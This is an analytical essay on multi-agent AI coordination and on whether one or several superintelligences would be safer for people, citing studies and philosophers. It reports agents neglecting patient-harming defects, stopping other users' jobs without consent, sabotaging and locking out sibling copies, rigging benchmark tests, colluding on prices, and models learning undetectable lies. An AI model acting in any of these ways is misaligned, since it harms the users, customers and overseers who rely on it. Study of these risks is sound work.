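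In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied miscoordination by comparing one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers. The agent and the team each had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. These targets were mutually exclusive. In a test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95 percent would already bring the average to $1,445.

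The study tested which target the agents would sacrifice. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Greater capability therefore didn't reliably make teams safer or less safe.

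Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they found that it harmed patients, they were more likely to leave the problem to someone else. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems accounted for 84 percent of the sepsis gap, but much less of the gap on the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

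In that study all the agents worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each user a separate agent and made the users share something scarce. Across 77 scenarios, it compared these teams of agents with a single coordinator that served every user. The table shows the results for two models when the separate agents could message one another. The first two rows give the percentage of the best achievable value, and the last gives the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

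| Shared resource | Opus 5: separate agents | Opus 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for software changes | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

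The causes varied. With the shared computing budget, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. OpenAI's GPT models and the Chinese model Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. When arranging meals and trips, agents often placed the order before reading a message about what someone wanted.

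Simple rules helped a great deal. Clearer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success at the clinic to 95 percent, better than the coordinator. With the computing budget, a team leader told to put the most valuable work first did better than the coordinator in groups of four and eight. These results are encouraging for a company that controls all its agents. But Paliskara and colleagues note that groups that form on their own may not have a leader available. Rival superintelligences would have no common employer to appoint one.

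Anthropic created a sharper conflict by telling three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies did not know about each other at first, but with every model tested, they soon began to sabotage each other's work. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one copy locking the others out or with no settlement within four hours. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one copy had first won by force and then restored the others' access.

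Several groups of Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a contest to see which programming language ran fastest. The agent using Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers accepted its victory. Rival superintelligences might hold similar contests instead of going to war. But these losers gave up only an assignment, and a machine whose final goal depended on the result would have much more reason to keep fighting.

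Agents can also cooperate too well. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, which they all bought at the same cost. In standard theory, sellers in such a market undercut one another until the price is barely above cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they still used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. Matching a visible price is far easier than planning a joint seizure of property, but the result shows that cutting off private messages may not be enough to keep machines from colluding.

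## Whether people are safer with one superintelligence or several

The agents that matched one another's prices cooperated well, but at their customers' expense. Several superintelligences could likewise cooperate at people's expense. Rivalry between the machines might also protect people, or it might lead to a war that kills them. With a single superintelligence, almost everything would depend on its goals.

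### A 10 percent chance or a 10 percent share

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue tentatively that people would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. They imagine that each new system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match those of humanity. If one system defeats all the others, it has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, whereas if many survive, about 10 percent of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people are more likely to survive in the second case because some of the powerful systems would advocate for them.

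Suppose the systems divide the universe equally, each has an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned, and aligned systems use their whole shares for people's benefit while the others use nothing for it. A single system then has a 10 percent chance of giving people everything, while a thousand systems almost certainly give them about a tenth. The expected total is the same, so anyone who values each additional galaxy as much as the last should be indifferent between the two. If the value of a share is its square root, the single system is worth 0.1 and a certain tenth is worth about 0.32, so several systems are better. Survival requires even less, because a tiny part of one aligned system's share could keep everyone alive.

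With only a few systems, however, people may have no ally. If three systems each have an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned, there is a 73 percent chance that none is. The number of allies people need also matters. The table compares one system with eleven and adds a more hopeful case, in which each system has a 90 percent chance of being aligned.

| Situation | Chance people are safe at 10% alignment | Chance people are safe at 90% alignment |
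|---|---|---|
| One system | 10% | 90% |
| Eleven systems, one ally is enough | 69% | Almost 100% |
| Eleven systems, people need a majority | 0.03% | 99.97% |
| Eleven systems, one enemy is fatal | Almost 0% | 31% |

Several systems are therefore much safer than one if a single aligned system can protect people from all the others, but much more dangerous if a single hostile system can kill them, for instance with an engineered disease. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say people may survive if a "critical mass" of the systems is aligned. At a 10 percent rate of alignment, their argument works only if that critical mass is small.

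### The danger of a long war

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could become civilian casualties of a conflict between machines, even if many of the machines were aligned. Suppose one ally among eleven systems is enough to keep people safe, but every year brings a 1 percent chance of a war that kills everyone. People start with a 69 percent chance of safety, which falls below the 10 percent offered by a single system after about 192 years. This comparison assumes that a single system's values don't change, so people face its danger only once. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if lasting conflict were likely enough, people might do better with a single system. Someone with a linear measure of value, who was otherwise indifferent between one system and several, would prefer one if there were any risk of destructive war.

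Threats could be worse than war. A superintelligence with rivals might threaten to torment people whom a rival cares about, while one without rivals would have nobody to extort. Suppose survival is worth 1, extinction 0, and a carried-out threat of this kind −20. If several superintelligences offered a 64 percent chance of survival and a 5 percent chance of a carried-out threat, their expected value would be 0.64 − 1, or −0.36. A single superintelligence with a 10 percent chance of being aligned would have a higher expected value, 0.1.

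### Failures that systems share

The figures for eleven systems assume that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. But developers may copy whichever training method first seems to work, and may use one AI system to help build the next. A hidden fault in the method could then affect all the systems.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that different models share faults. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

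Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Similarly, having many superintelligences might do little to improve a person's chance of finding an ally among them if the systems all reject the same people.

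These tests measured errors of knowledge and judgement, which may not resemble errors in a system's goals. Random guessing is also a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even independent systems would choose the same ones more often than chance predicts. But the results make it hard to assume that different companies' systems will fail independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise calls company and architecture weak proxies for independence, and recommends comparing how the models behave.

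Shared errors also weaken the hope that machines could supervise one another. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes.

Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that all eleven systems are alike, either all aligned or all misaligned, and a 20 percent chance that they are independent. If each system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 22 percent, compared with 69 percent if the systems were certain to be independent. If each has a 90 percent chance, the chance that none is misaligned is 78 percent, compared with 31. So similarity makes people less safe if one aligned system would be enough to protect them, but safer if one misaligned system would be enough to cause disaster. Kirk-Giannini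 and Goldstein add that variety helps to protect the systems from one another but could also make it harder to align them all by the same method.

The difficulty of alignment could make developers' results similar, as Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). If alignment is easy, nearly every developer will manage it, but if it takes unusual care, each additional developer adds to the chance that one of them is overconfident, reckless or in a hurry.

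### Whether anyone needs people as allies

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that even without many aligned systems, people might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. A small state has this influence when its support can change the result. If two machines each have 49 percent of all power and people have 2 percent, people can decide who wins. But if three machines have 40, 35 and 23 percent and people have 2, the machines can ignore people, because any two machines can defeat the third without help and no single machine can get a majority by adding people to its side.

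In the first case, people could demand protection in return for their support. But like any weak member of a balance of power, they would be safe only while neither machine won. Preventing either machine from winning would be difficult if both were changing quickly and people couldn't tell which was ahead.

In Carlsmith's view, the number of dominant systems matters less than whether people still have power. Humans have no single ruler, yet chimpanzees have no say in how humans run the world. Carlsmith thinks people would be in a tenuous position if nearly all of the most capable systems sought power against people's wishes and drove most economic and scientific growth. These systems could compete fiercely with one another, as nations do, without any of them protecting people. Carlsmith adds that some AI systems may help people defend themselves, so a system that seeks power won't necessarily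 get it.

Peace between the machines could be as bad for people as war. When rivals bargain, each one's share depends on what it could get without a deal, so people with no power to resist and no powerful ally have nothing to bargain with. If the paperclip and thumbtack machines divide the Earth between them, the deal can be fair to both and still leave people nowhere to live.

A small amount of influence could make a great difference. Suppose the machines merge into a successor that gives 90 percent of its weight to a linear goal and 10 percent to people, whose utility is the square root of their share. If y is that share, the successor maximises

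0.9(1 − y) + 0.1√y

which is greatest when y is about 0.3 percent. That is much less than a tenth, but 0.3 percent of the universe is vastly more than people need to survive. With no weight at all, they get nothing. An ally can thus be very valuable to people even if it is too weak to win a war, provided that it is strong enough for the others to include it in the settlement.

### Aligned with whom?

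So far, "aligned" has meant aligned with people in general. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, shows how a system could instead serve only some of them. It could maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, as a merged machine might do with its founders' goals. The weights could range from equal for everyone to all on one person. A company might weight people by the number of its shares they own, which would leave most people with a weight of zero.

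Hibbard suggests that several systems, each serving a different owner, might cooperate and negotiate a shared utility function to protect the people they serve. Such a deal could prevent a war between the owners but would offer little to anyone who owned no system.

Hibbard calls the choice between one system and many a dilemma, because interactions between several superintelligences would be too hard to predict for anyone to be confident they would help people, while a single system would have absolute power over humanity. Whoever controlled that system would be tempted to abuse its power. Armies have usually needed soldiers willing to obey, but military AI could let a small group rule by force without them. Hibbard says he has somewhat libertarian instincts, but he still worries that giving every group its own system would create dangerous competition and make safety rules difficult to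 enforce.

### What a singleton could prevent, and what could correct it

Bostrom describes advantages and disadvantages of both a singleton and a multipolar world. A singleton could stop arms races and a wasteful race to colonize space. It could also change which traits competition rewards, to keep evolution from leading to a terrible outcome. If people established a singleton by agreement before anyone had a decisive lead, it might distribute the benefits more equally than whoever would otherwise have won.

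The main danger of a singleton is that it turns out to be bad. States can go bad too, but with a singleton, in Bostrom's words, "All the eggs are in one basket." Today, some of a badly governed state's people can emigrate. Its neighbours may invade, overtake it economically or supply it with better technology, and their success can inspire reform. None of this can happen under a singleton, because it has no neighbours. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might preserve a variety of societies within itself to reduce the risk, but a bad one could abolish them.

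These corrections work better against some failures than others. Rivals tend to overtake a state that ruins its economy, but they have much less effect on one that is rich, powerful and cruel to people who produce nothing. If people no longer contribute to the machines' economy, a machine that neglects them may do better than one that doesn't. Emigration also requires at least one place that will accept the people who leave.

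Bostrom also notes two practical drawbacks of a singleton. Some singletons would need extra layers of bureaucracy, which might outweigh the gains from coordination. Creating a singleton by force against opponents with significant power could start the kind of war the singleton was supposed to prevent.

### Learning from mistakes

If the first superintelligence can take control of the world, its developers have only one chance to align it. If several systems coexist and none can win outright, people may be able to study the first failures and build better successors. Suppose the first system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, and each failure raises the chance for the next by 10 percentage points. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is then

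1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5

or about 85 percent. If people learned nothing between attempts, it would be 41 percent.

This is a powerful advantage, but people have to survive each failure and learn the right lesson from it, and a later system has to gain influence in a world where earlier ones already have it. Carlsmith warns that punishing a system for lying may teach it to tell only the lies that nobody detects. More capable systems would be better at hiding their aims, so if people saw fewer failures, the problem could have been solved or could have become harder to see.

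Carlsmith gives historical examples on both sides. Nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in nuclear power use in countries such as the United States, which suggests that frightening failures can change policy. But knowing about a danger isn't enough if many separate actors gain by ignoring it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and the world still hasn't solved climate change.

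People also know less about how to prepare for a world with many AI systems. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), says that with a singleton the task is fairly clear, since people have to align it, but that with many AIs "we kind of have no real clue what's going on". This is a reason to study worlds with many AIs more, but it doesn't show that a singleton is safer, because people can understand a task and still fail at it.

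### The case for decentralised development

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) criticises the field for imagining progress as a race to build one superintelligent agent. Developers compare single models on benchmarks, forecasters try to predict when the first artificial general intelligence will arrive, and most alignment research concerns one system. The paper calls for more attention to teams and institutions made up of many AI agents.

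Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to stay ahead of China partly because superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues consider that fear reasonable, but point out that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. The plan would require the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war.

Supporters of decentralisation disagree about how far it should go. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a hands-off approach that would place no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Its advocates would sell chips even to adversaries, since they think export controls concentrate power and could lead to a world government. Hendrycks and colleagues' own plan, the Multipolar Strategy, combines deterrence between several powerful states with strict efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and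 other rogue actors. If one enemy can be fatal, whether access is limited to several states or open to everyone may matter more than whether there are one or two leading powers.

Carlsmith's 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, raises a deeper objection to open competition. Some competition leaves every participant worse off, so they all have a reason to agree to stop. But some agents may like what the others want to prevent. Carlsmith imagines agents like locusts, which value growth and consumption for their own sake. Such an agent might burn a galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 percent faster. The locusts would refuse to sign a treaty against this, even though the paperclip machine would sign because it wants the galaxy for paperclips.

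Carlsmith doubts that what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption always holds. This is the assumption that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works and use what they gain for good ends. Good agents may refuse to lie or cause suffering along the way, and they may have to protect fragile human bodies that their rivals can threaten. If so, good agents that start with 10 percent of all power may not keep 10 percent.

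Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require considerable limits on competition, such as a bar on creating locust-like agents. But the power to enforce such limits could produce tyranny or permanent stagnation. Carlsmith is also unsure how bad a world of unrestrained competition would be. If any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, even the locusts might have experiences that matter.

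One possible compromise is several superintelligences under common rules. Saklakov mentions international agreements, verification of AI systems and off switches that several parties monitor. A joint authority that nobody could defy would itself be a singleton, and people would have to keep some control over it, because machines could use it to enforce a settlement that excluded people.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

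Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about which future to prefer. Suppose a single system has a 10 percent chance of using the whole universe well and otherwise kills everyone. With several systems, people have a 60 percent chance of surviving with 5 percent of the universe and a 40 percent chance of extinction. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive should choose several systems, but someone who values a future in proportion to the share of the universe used well should choose one, because the expected share is 10 percent with one system and 3 percent with several.

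No experiment could settle that dispute, or how much worse torture is than extinction, or whether a secure life under a dictator is better than a freer life with a greater risk of war. People may also disagree about whether an AI should give everyone's interests equal weight.

Other disagreements are about facts, some much easier to investigate than others. Researchers can already test whether different models share faults, and can try to find out whether a training method that aligns one system also works on another. They have far less evidence about whether one ally could protect people from ten hostile superintelligences, or how often such machines would go to war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's preference for several systems depends heavily on the last two questions.
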